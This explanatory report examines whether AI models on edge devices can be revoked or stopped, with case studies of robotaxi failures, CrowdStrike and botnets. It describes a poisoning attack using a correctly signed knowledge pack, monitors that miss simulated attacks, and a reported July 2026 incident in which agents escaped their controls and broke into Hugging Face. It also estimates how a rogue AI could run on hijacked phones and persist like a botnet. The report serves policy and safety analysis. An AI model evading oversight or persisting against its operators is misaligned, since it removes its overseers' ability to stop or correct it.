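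Then they made a pack that would pass any such check. They chose 30 questions that the assistant, a model with 3 billion weights, had answered correctly. For each one, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these passages to the documents and signed the new pack with the publisher's current key. Both programs accepted it. The assistant then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one.

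Checks on the answers themselves hardly helped. One check asked whether the answer appeared in a retrieved passage, and another whether a passage supported it. Together they stopped one of the 14 planted answers, because the false passages contained and supported the other 13. A signature on any file, including model weights, shows who released it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true or safe. If a vendor signs a model that contains a backdoor, every device that follows the rules will install it. The publisher has to find such faults before signing.

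### Withdrawing a model from devices that are offline

Revocation works only if notice of it reaches the device. How the notice gets there differs greatly across the five connectivity regimes, which range from a permanent cloud connection (C0) to physical isolation (C4).

| Regime | How a revocation arrives | How long a withdrawn model can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The provider stops the model on its own servers | No longer than the provider allows |
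| C1 | At the next synchronisation | Usually a short time |
| C2 | In the next scheduled connection | Until the device next connects |
| C3 | As a signed file through an approved channel | Until the operator delivers the file |
| C4 | By hand | Until someone carries the file in and installs it |

Suppose a company has a maintenance assistant on 200 ships. Each ship connects once every 14 days, and the connections are spread evenly over that period. Seven days after the company withdraws the model, about 100 ships are still using it. After 14 days the number should be zero, but a ship that misses its port call will keep using it for longer.

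In *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026), Microsoft advises customers not to rely on live revocation for disconnected systems. It says these systems must be able to check their software and enforce their rules locally. If the hardware can't protect the model or prove its own state, Microsoft advises operators to postpone risky operations or have them approved again. Microsoft sells security products for this market, but its point about revocation is hard to dispute, because a disconnected device can't receive the command.

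An owner who doesn't want to lose a local model can keep it running by disconnecting the device, because neither a revocation nor a replacement can then reach it. This doesn't work with a hosted model, since disconnecting ends the service.

The options also depend on what the operator wants to withdraw. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that an operator can revoke a single knowledge pack or adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one task). With complete weights, the operator can only go back to an earlier version. If many phones have trained a model together through federated learning, the operator effectively can't remove one phone's contribution, because the server has already mixed it with the others.

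### A licence that runs out

A vendor can avoid having to reach every device by making permission to run the model temporary. The device then stops when it hears nothing. A licence of this kind could work as follows:

1. The vendor encrypts the weights, so that the file is useless without a key.
2. The device uses attestation to prove which software it is running.
3. If the vendor's server approves, it sends the key together with an end date, in a form that only that device's secure hardware can use.
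4. The secure hardware releases the key to the approved software until the end date.
5. The device asks for a new licence before the old one runs out. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the server refuses.

Microsoft recommends a related scheme in which weights, keys and data are released on a renewable lease. The lease ends when new evidence from the device no longer matches the approved state.

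It is hard to decide how long the licence should last. With a 30-day licence, a device that renews just before the vendor withdraws the model and then goes offline can run it for up to 30 more days. If the vendor's server fails for 30 days, or the vendor goes bankrupt and shuts the server down, the model stops working on every device. The licence length determines both how long a withdrawn model can keep running and how long an outage devices can withstand, so the vendor can't shorten one without shortening the other. A one-day licence would end misuse quickly, but a one-day server outage would disable the model on every device. A ten-day grace period doesn't solve this, because it turns a 30-day licence into a 40-day one.

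The vendor can still choose when devices renew. The table shows the share of devices that would have stopped during a server outage under two renewal schedules. In the first, each device renews only on the last day of its licence, and those days are spread evenly over the month. In the second, every device renews daily.

| Days since the outage began | Renewal on the last day | Daily renewal |
|---|---|---|
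| 1 | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 0% |
| 20 | 67% | 0% |
| 29 | 97% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

Daily renewal gives the vendor 29 days to repair the server before anyone notices. It also means that a withdrawal reaches connected devices within a day. But devices that go offline at the moment of withdrawal have almost 30 days left, instead of 15 on average. That seems a good trade-off for a vendor worried mainly about accidents, though it is a worse one for a vendor worried about owners who disconnect on purpose.

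A ship or a remote clinic would also need a way to renew without the internet, for example with a signed licence on a memory stick. An isolated site can use the scheme only if somebody delivers each new licence on time.

### What the hardware has to do

An expiring licence is much harder to enforce than an ordinary password because it restrains the person holding the device. The simplest attack is to change the date. If the licence ends on 30 June, the owner can set the clock back to 1 June every morning. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's expiry check has this weakness because it relies on the device's clock. The secure hardware therefore needs its own clock that the owner can't change, or a counter that only goes up, such as one that counts hours of use. If a 30-day licence were counted as 720 hours of use, however, someone who used the model for eight hours a day would have it for 90 days.

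The hardware must also protect the weights while the model is running. Encryption protects the stored file, but the weights must be decrypted before the processor can use them. Microsoft warns that a compromised program can then steal the decrypted weights, and that the machine's operator may be able to read them unless the protection covers the whole path, including the graphics or AI chip and its drivers. Someone who extracts the weights once has a file that doesn't expire and can copy it to machines that don't check for a licence.

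The case for expiring licences is strongest for models embedded in expensive products, such as vehicles or medical devices, whose makers design the chips and software together. On a laptop, they would probably stop most ordinary users, but few determined ones, from running a model after its licence expires. They would also make every honest customer depend on the vendor's server.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

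If a model needs a key from a licence server, the developer can stop it from running by withholding the key. The developer cannot do this with published weights, because they run without a key.

Deleting the public copy of a model achieves little once people have downloaded it, as with the 4chan model that Hugging Face took down. If a million people had the file and 99.9% of them deleted it on request, 1,000 copies would remain, and anyone who kept one could upload it again.

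Blocking the file by its hash wouldn't work for long either. The hash changes when someone alters a single weight, and compressing a model to 4 bits alters nearly all of them. A hosting site would need to recognise thousands of variants that look like new models. An operating system that refused to run any model without an approved signature would be more effective, but it would also stop researchers and hobbyists from running their own models, and people could get around it by installing a different operating system.

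The developer may have no legal right to make users stop using a model. For example, the copyright permission in Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence is perpetual and irrevocable for those who keep to its terms. Google can publish a better version and explain what was wrong with the old one, and many users will switch because newer open models tend to be more capable. But users who want the old model because of its fault, such as refusals that are easy to remove, have no reason to switch.

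For other users the same permanence is a benefit. A hospital that has tested a version of Gemma 4 can keep using that exact version for ten years, but it has to find out about faults and repair them itself.

### Who else could use the off switch?

The best argument for remote control is that developers find serious faults after release. If an assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines, a vendor with a working update channel can correct it on most connected phones within days. Without such a channel, the vendor can only publish a warning, which many people may not read.

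Remote disabling can also prevent thieves from using stolen equipment. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. According to CNN's local source, they moved some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away, but couldn't start the harvesters because they had been locked remotely. Similarly, the maker of a car or robot could use the same kind of connection to stop an AI model embedded in it.

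Most people would probably approve of the decision to lock the stolen machines, but the command would have worked even if they had not been stolen. Whoever can send it can also stop the harvester of a farmer who has fallen behind with payments or who lives in a country under sanctions. A government that can give orders to the manufacturer can in effect send the command too. The risk is greater when one company supplies most of the machines in a country and has its headquarters in another.

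An attacker would need the manufacturer's signing key or control of its update system, but with either one could get past even careful checks by the devices. The layered program on the Raspberry Pi accepted the poisoned pack because the right key had signed it, and it would accept a harmful command for the same reason. Remote control therefore lets someone with the signing key disable every device that trusts it, without having to break into each one separately.

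Vendors can make unauthorised commands harder to send by splitting the signing authority among several organisations. Suppose a shutdown command needs signatures from any two of three organisations, and each has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, already separates signing roles. Splitting the authority doesn't help much against a government if all three organisations are in its jurisdiction, and it slows down urgent repairs.

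Separating the power to stop a model from the power to replace it would also help. In Chrome, Google has both, and the owner can only accept the current version or go without the model. A vendor could instead let owners keep the last version they accepted, with a clear warning, and reserve compulsory removal for faults that endanger other people. That would leave some faulty models running. This seems acceptable for an assistant that summarises its owner's messages, because the owner bears most of the risk, but it is much less acceptable for a model that steers a car.

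## What happens when a system that people rely on stops?

Engineers use the term safe state for the condition that a machine should enter when it fails or when someone stops it. Switching off is usually good enough for a laptop, but it may not be for a lift, a medical alarm or a car. A self-driving car, for example, needs somewhere to stop before anyone orders it to stop.

In a typical lift, springs press the brakes shut, and an electric current holds them open while the cabin moves. If the power fails, the brakes close and the cabin stops. The passengers can't fall, but they may be stuck between floors, so some lifts have a backup battery to move the cabin to the nearest floor and open the doors.

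If a car's driving system fails on a motorway, the car is safer at the roadside than in its lane, but it has to keep driving to get there. If it takes 15 seconds to slow steadily from 100 km/h to a stop on the hard shoulder, the car must steer, brake and monitor traffic for about 200 metres after the fault. It therefore needs backup equipment that works when the main system fails.

A medical alarm, such as a pendant that an old person presses after a fall, has no safe off state. A dead alarm is also easy to miss, because a working one is silent too until someone presses it. The best its maker can do is add a battery and have the alarm send a regular signal to a monitoring centre, which treats a missing signal as a fault. If the signal is daily, a failure can go unnoticed for 24 hours. In December 2023, British phone companies paused compulsory moves from copper to internet-based lines after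 some alarms had failed when people needed them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told the state's utilities regulator that it had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars drive themselves and treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. These staff advise the car's software but don't steer, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents can move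 a stopped car remotely.

For the first five hours this worked without notable problems. At about 5 pm requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed most of the service the next day.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and somebody had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. But it also describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, and seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic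 caused some of the stops, and that some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way.

It is unclear why so many requests piled up. Spread evenly from noon to 11 pm, 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If staffing was similar in December and every crossing had needed a check, each person would have received one request every six or seven minutes. That seems manageable, even though the same staff also serve other cities. The requests must therefore have been concentrated in much shorter periods, taken a long time to answer, or reached only some of the staff.

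When requests arrive even slightly faster than staff can answer them, long waits build up. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 70 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait five minutes. The waiting cars also get in the way of others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is hard to do if the system treats each car as independent.

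CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives a different explanation, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. Waymo's filing describes slow answers but no lost connection. The difference matters because hiring more staff shortens a queue but doesn't help a car that can't reach them. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blamed rules that require one. By Waymo's own account, though, the cars waited because of confirmation checks that the company had set up out of caution when its fleet was much smaller.

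When traffic lights lose power, waiting at an intersection is a reasonable fallback for one self-driving car that can't determine whether to proceed, but a poor one for hundreds of cars in the same district. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. They reached someone in charge only after the mayor intervened. A Waymo manager told the city's supervisors that the company hadn't cancelled trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations.

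Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests from its cars about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there send fewer requests. Marking a region this way moves a decision from remote staff to the car, which is probably the right direction, but it makes safety depend more on the car's software at busy intersections, where nobody will catch its mistakes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

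A power cut is a mild test compared with an earthquake, which could also take out mobile masts and block roads. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after this failure regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes both. Backup staff would help only if the cars could still connect to them.

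### Wuhan and other stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of main roads in Wuhan. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* cites a Reuters report of at least 100 stopped cars, in a city where Baidu had more than 1,000. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into the traffic. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road and that several other vehicles ran into the back of stopped cars.

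The same article says that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. If so, the software worked as Baidu had designed it, and the fault lay in treating a traffic lane as a safe place to stop. But the article gives no source for this. The police spoke only of a "system failure", and by late July neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

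The article also describes a late draft of a national safety standard that requires a car to use its own systems to cope with a bad connection or the loss of remote help. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, the final standard takes effect in July 2027 and sets rules for when and how a car carries out a minimum-risk strategy.

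Other stoppages had little to do with software faults. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco, and some ran out of battery and had to be towed (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). In November, several stalled on flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Human drivers can get stuck in a jam or a flood too, but they can usually push the car aside or wave an ambulance past.

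### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

The best-measured case of many machines failing together involved security software, not AI. CrowdStrike's software runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new threats. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update. The software expected 20 pieces of information but the new file called for 21, so the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

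CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The figure comes from a model and excludes smaller firms and other countries.

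Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that already had it. The security software loads early when Windows starts, so an affected computer usually crashed again before it could go online and fetch the correction. Otherwise, somebody had to start it in a special recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a 48-digit key, and some companies had stored these keys on servers that had also crashed. At 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take over 2 million hours of work. In practice, some machines recovered after repeated restarts, and technicians could repair others with prepared USB sticks. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again after six days and about 99% after ten.

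A vendor-managed AI model could fail in the same way, since the vendor also sends one file to many devices. The checks that devices make before installing an update wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the file was genuine and came from CrowdStrike. Sending it out in stages would have helped. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since adopted staged releases for such files.

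These computers all ran the software locally. Running software locally lets a device keep working when it loses its connection, but does not protect it from a fault that the vendor has already installed.

### Products that stopped with their provider

When a provider goes out of business, a device that depends on its servers can stop working for good, even if nothing in it is broken. Moxie was a $799 robot that talked with children aged 5 to 10 about feelings and friendship. Its maker, Embodied, announced in late 2024 that an expected investment had fallen through and it was closing. Moxie's conversations ran on language models in the cloud, so parents had to explain to their children that the robot would soon stop talking.

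Embodied then released an update that let owners connect the robot to their own server, using a free program called OpenMoxie. This kept some robots working, but only for owners who installed the update in time and could set up the server. OpenMoxie also relied at first on OpenAI's hosted models, which the owner had to pay for, so the robots still needed the cloud.

The Humane AI Pin was a badge with a camera and a voice assistant. It cost $699, plus $24 a month for a subscription. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy much of Humane for $116 million, and owners learned that the pins' servers would shut down in ten days. After that, the voice assistant would no longer work, though the pins could still show their battery level. Most owners got no refund.

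A fuller rescue is possible, as with Vector, a small toy robot whose maker, Anki, closed in 2019. Volunteers later wrote wire-pod, a program that recognises Vector's voice commands on a computer in the owner's home. Recognising commands is much easier than supporting Moxie's open-ended conversation was in 2024, but phones can now run small language models that hold a conversation.

The strongest practical argument for edge deployment as a form of resilience is that a downloaded model keeps working without its provider. But this only helps if the whole task runs locally. A Waymo car does nearly all its driving on board, but having to wait for one remote confirmation still held it up.

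### Drones that carry on without a link

Other systems are designed to keep operating when they lose their connection, because their designers regard the loss as an enemy attack. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A jammed drone usually misses, so developers have added small computers that recognise an object in the camera image and steer toward it. The pilot picks the target, the computer locks on, and the drone completes the attack even if the link fails. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, for example, makes a module that guides the drone over the last 500 metres.

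Drones have a success rate of 10 to 20% with manual control and 70 to 80% with such guidance, according to Bondar (2025), *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. These figures are rough, and jamming and pilots' skill vary widely along the front. The gain is large enough to explain why both armies want the technology.

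Evidence that drones choose their own targets in combat is much weaker. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone it described as programmed to attack without a data link. The panel didn't establish that any Kargu-2 had selected and hit a target on its own. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for targets by itself. Ukraine had examined captured drones, but it is a party to the war.

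Even the well-documented kind of autonomy, in which a drone finishes its attack after losing its link, makes the attack harder to call off. A pilot who sees a civilian car drive up can turn the drone away until the last moment, but only while the link works. If the link fails 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 km/h arrives 18 seconds later. A drone that searches an area alone could be beyond the pilot's control for half an hour, and an order to stop because of a ceasefire might come in that time.

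The designer could have the drone break off its attack when it loses contact, but then the enemy could defeat every attack with a jammer. Robotaxis that stop whenever they lose contact have a similar weakness, because anyone with a jammer can use them to block a road. A link that is hard to jam could keep a human in charge of the drone, and both armies fly many drones that unwind a thin optical cable behind them. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

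### What makes stopping expensive

The harm from a stop depends heavily on whether machines fail one at a time or together. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and a crew that can clear 10 an hour. If each car breaks down independently once in 1,000 days, there is about one breakdown a day, and the crew clears it in minutes. If a shared fault instead stops all the cars once in 1,000 days, each car is as reliable as before, but the crew needs 100 hours to clear them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Such systems leave little spare time or capacity to notice an error and respond. Waymo's remote staff had too little time and capacity on the evening of the power cut.

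People also need spare capacity outside the system they rely on. Wuhan managed without Baidu's robotaxis for about four months, until they returned to three districts in August, as 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports. Residents still had buses, the metro and taxis with drivers. If the robotaxis had already put the other taxis out of business, the same suspension would have disrupted the city far more.

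A substitute doesn't help much if people can't switch to it quickly. Airlines hit by the CrowdStrike failure could write boarding passes by hand, but they couldn't reschedule thousands of crew members that way. In San Francisco, first responders moved at least two Waymo cars themselves, which took them away from other emergencies. Both the city and Waymo agree that moving the cars shouldn't be first responders' job.

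People may also lose the ability to do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI that points out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, while many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual displays. Occasional practice may therefore need to cover judgement as much as handling.

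How much people rely on a system affects whether anyone will switch it off. A regulator can suspend a robotaxi fleet fairly easily while most people travel by other means. It can also stop only part of a service. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo off its freeways after problems in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). An authority that finds a serious fault in a system with no substitute has a much harder choice, because stopping the system could hurt more people than the fault. It can make that choice easier by paying for backup capacity that looks wasteful in normal times, such as staff who still do the work by hand.

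## Could an AI system running on many devices be shut down?

Whether an AI system can be stopped depends mainly on who wants to keep it running. A vendor that controls the product can switch off every device it can reach, but nobody can stop everyone who has downloaded the weights and wants to keep using them. The hardest case is a rogue AI, a system that acts against its own operators and might spread to devices whose owners never installed it. No such system seems to have a well-documented record of surviving for long outside its operators' control, so the evidence comes from calculations, older malware and crisis exercises.

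### Products with a vendor, and weights without one

Even a vendor that can reach every device first has to notice that something is wrong.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how companies are building emergency controls to stop AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since overhauled its response so that an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

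A brake of this kind depends on its monitor, and monitors miss many attacks. Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only 8 every time. A monitor also needs access to the agent's activity, which a vendor usually lacks when the model runs on someone's phone.

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells businesses a switch that blocks the credentials an agent uses to reach other services. This could work for an agent on a phone too, because the agent would lose access to the business's accounts even if its model kept running. The switch wouldn't stop an agent that had found another way into those accounts.

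No vendor can shut down a model whose weights have been published, so a government would have to control the hardware instead. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Such a chip could block any model, including one with published weights. But the proposal concerns cutting-edge AI chips, and ordinary phones and laptops already run smaller models without them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree that every chip needs the mechanism, and engineers would have to make it much harder to bypass.

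### Why systems become hard to unplug

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can't we just unplug it?*, came from a conversation at the British foreign ministry, where officials asked whether they could unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The post describes six properties that would make this difficult.

| Property | Why it makes stopping difficult | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The harm comes before anyone can react | CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already crashed |
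| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices the system's growing power or harmful aim | A backdoor that stays inactive during safety tests |
| Robustness | The system has no single part whose failure would stop it | An online service with copies in several data centres |
| Dependence | Stopping the system hurts people who rely on it | A bank that is "too big to fail" |
| Defence | The system can retaliate, or has legal or public protection | A company that fights a ban in court |
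| Expansionism | The system copies itself or grows faster than people can remove it | A computer virus or an invasive species |

According to the post, any one of these may be enough if it is strong. Robustness and dependence don't require a hostile system, since engineers routinely remove single points of failure and companies want customers to rely on their products. The post predicts that dependence will cause trouble first, partly because people become attached to AI systems they regard as friends. The children who owned Moxie robots had no say when the company closed, but millions of adults with a similar attachment could put pressure on a government.

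Better tools for examining models could make harmful aims easier to detect, and backup capacity reduces dependence. The post identifies no clear remedy for robustness. It suggests that once a system is copying itself freely, it's probably too late to start licensing and monitoring computers. It also raises the question of who the "we" in its title is. A phone's owner, its manufacturer and two governments might all disagree about whether a system should stop.

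If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* makes a more pessimistic case. It belongs to the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The argument has three steps:

1. The most powerful models run in data centres, and companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue.
2. An AI smarter than people would have a reason to hide its plans until it could escape.
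3. By the time its operators noticed, it could be running in a hostile state's data centre, or as smaller and more efficient copies on stolen computers.

The website also says that companies have repeatedly seen models plan to steal their own weights and have dismissed each case as incompetence or the result of a contrived test.

OpenAI's new procedures weaken the first step a little, because they commit it to pausing suspicious activity by default. But the company introduced them only after a break-in. The second step assumes an AI far more capable than its operators, so tests of current models can't settle it. The third depends partly on what stolen computers can run, which can be estimated.

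### Could hijacked phones run a leading model?

Take a model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 GB

If each phone lends 4 GB of memory, the model needs 125 phones. The usual way to divide a model over the internet is to give each device a group of consecutive layers. The first phone does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the next, and so on down the line. The model needs each token before it can start on the next one, as *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) explains, so the phones can't work on several tokens of the same answer at once. This gives a minimum time:

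time per token ≥ number of devices × delay per hop

If each of the 125 hops, including the return to the first phone, takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes 6.25 seconds. A long reasoning answer of 20,000 tokens would take almost 35 hours.

This leaves out computing time. At 60 GB per second, a phone takes 67 milliseconds to read its 4 GB of weights, so a model that used all its weights would add 8.3 seconds per token. A mixture-of-experts model that used 3% of them would add only about 0.25 seconds, so nearly all the waiting would come from the delay between phones.

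Real systems are slow too. Petals, a project that links volunteers' graphics cards over the internet, ran BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion weights, at roughly one step per second. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) identifies communication as the main bottleneck. Its system, BloomBee, reduced average delay by up to 43% compared with earlier systems. Its designers still aim for high total output on work that nobody is waiting for, because internet delays are so long. *Parallax* (2025) describes a system that schedules work across scattered consumer graphics cards and also reports large gains. Better scheduling can avoid slow devices and connections, but the model still has to generate the tokens of an answer one after another.

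The limit applies to each answer, not to the network's total output. If 125 requests moved through the phones at the same time, the network could produce about 20 tokens per second in all. That would be of little use for planning an attack step by step, but might be enough to write thousands of short fraudulent messages.

Phones also drop out when they lose their connection or their owners switch them off. If each phone is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 125 are available at once only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁵). With two phones for each part of the model, the whole model is available almost 99% of the time, but the network needs 250 phones.

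Using fewer, larger devices would reduce the delay more than better scheduling would. The table shows only the delay from 50-millisecond hops, with all weights at 4 bits.

| Model | Memory lent by each device | Devices | Delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 4 GB (phone) | 125 | 6.25 s |
| 1 trillion weights | 20 GB (graphics card) | 25 | 1.25 s |
| 1 trillion weights | 100 GB (large desktop) | 5 | 0.25 s |
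| 120 billion weights | 4 GB (phone) | 15 | 0.75 s |
| 7 billion weights | 4 GB (phone) | 1 | None |

Shorter hops would also help. A hop between computers in the same office may take about a millisecond, which would reduce the delay for 125 devices to an eighth of a second. If a small companion model predicted upcoming tokens well enough for the large model to accept three per pass on average, the 6.25-second delay would fall to about 2.1 seconds per token.

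A model that fits on one device is not subject to the limit. Such a model can have up to about 7 billion weights on a phone, or 40 billion on the largest consumer graphics card. A laptop can also run a much larger model by reading most of it from its drive, though this is usually slow. A rogue system using ordinary devices would therefore do better with many complete copies of a small model than with one large model spread across them. Those copies would be less capable than the best hosted models, but if models that fit on a single graphics card continue to lag by roughly a year or less, the gap protects against any particular capability only temporarily.

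### How long botnets survive

Criminals already run software on millions of devices without the owners' consent. A botnet is a network of such devices that takes commands from whoever controls it. Botnets are the closest measured precedent for a rogue AI running on many devices, and attempts to take down two of them had very different results.

Conficker, a worm that spread between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Defenders cut off its operators by sinkholing, or redirecting the infected machines' requests for commands to servers the defenders control. This did not remove the worm, and more than five million machines were still infected in January 2011. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole's records to measure how quickly infections disappeared. Six years after the sinkholing, nearly a million machines were still infected, although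 the attackers had abandoned Conficker. If the two counts are comparable, the number halved roughly every two years.

Emotet spread mainly through fraudulent emails and had infected more than 1.6 million machines, according to a US Justice Department figure reported by Trend Micro. *Operation Reacharound* (Paganini, 2021) recounts how authorities from eight countries took over at least 700 of its servers in January 2021. Police also removed the software from infected computers. Trend Micro saw no Emotet activity in the month after the takedown. But Emotet returned in November 2021 with new control servers, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Its operators relied on another criminal group, TrickBot, for a first foothold. The researchers who spotted the new version thought it was still fairly small.

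Conficker's infections continued after its operators had gone. Emotet lost its infected machines, but the people running it remained. A botnet without central servers is harder to disrupt. Mozi, which infects internet-connected devices such as home routers, passes messages directly between them. In late 2023 someone sent out an update meant to dismantle it, but more than two years later some infected devices were still communicating and spreading the software.

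Owners would be more likely to notice a language model on their devices than botnet software, which is tiny and may go unnoticed for years. A language model takes up gigabytes, heats the device and can drain a phone in a few hours. But sinkholing might be less effective against an AI system. It makes a botnet fairly harmless because infected machines do little without commands, which a capable model with a goal of its own wouldn't need. Cutting the model's communications would prevent its copies from coordinating but might not stop each one.

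### Could present systems persist on their own?

Sceptics doubt that today's AI has the means to survive against its operators' wishes. *Can't we just unplug it?* takes the risk seriously but judges that building robust systems of this kind was still beyond the AI of its time. *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, a 2026 opinion piece in Advisor Perspectives, argues that AI "isn't magic, malevolent, or secretly sentient". It recommends confidential reporting of serious incidents, outside audits of laboratories' security and clearer liability for harm, and predicts that policymakers will be able to keep AI agents under control with reasonable rules like these.

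The July break-in at Hugging Face weakens the sceptical view, since it showed that current agents can escape their intended controls and cooperate in attacking another company. But to survive for months, a rogue system would also have to keep finding suitable hardware, avoid detection and replace copies that people delete. The break-in is much weaker evidence for those abilities.

If a system tried to keep itself running, a few rented or stolen servers would probably suit it better than thousands of phones, because they could run a stronger model at a useful speed. But the servers would also be easier to find and switch off, as long as the owner or the local government cooperated.

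### Three emergency options with global reach

The worst case would be a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research institute RAND, examines what the United States could do about such an AI alone and at short notice. The paper considers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI.

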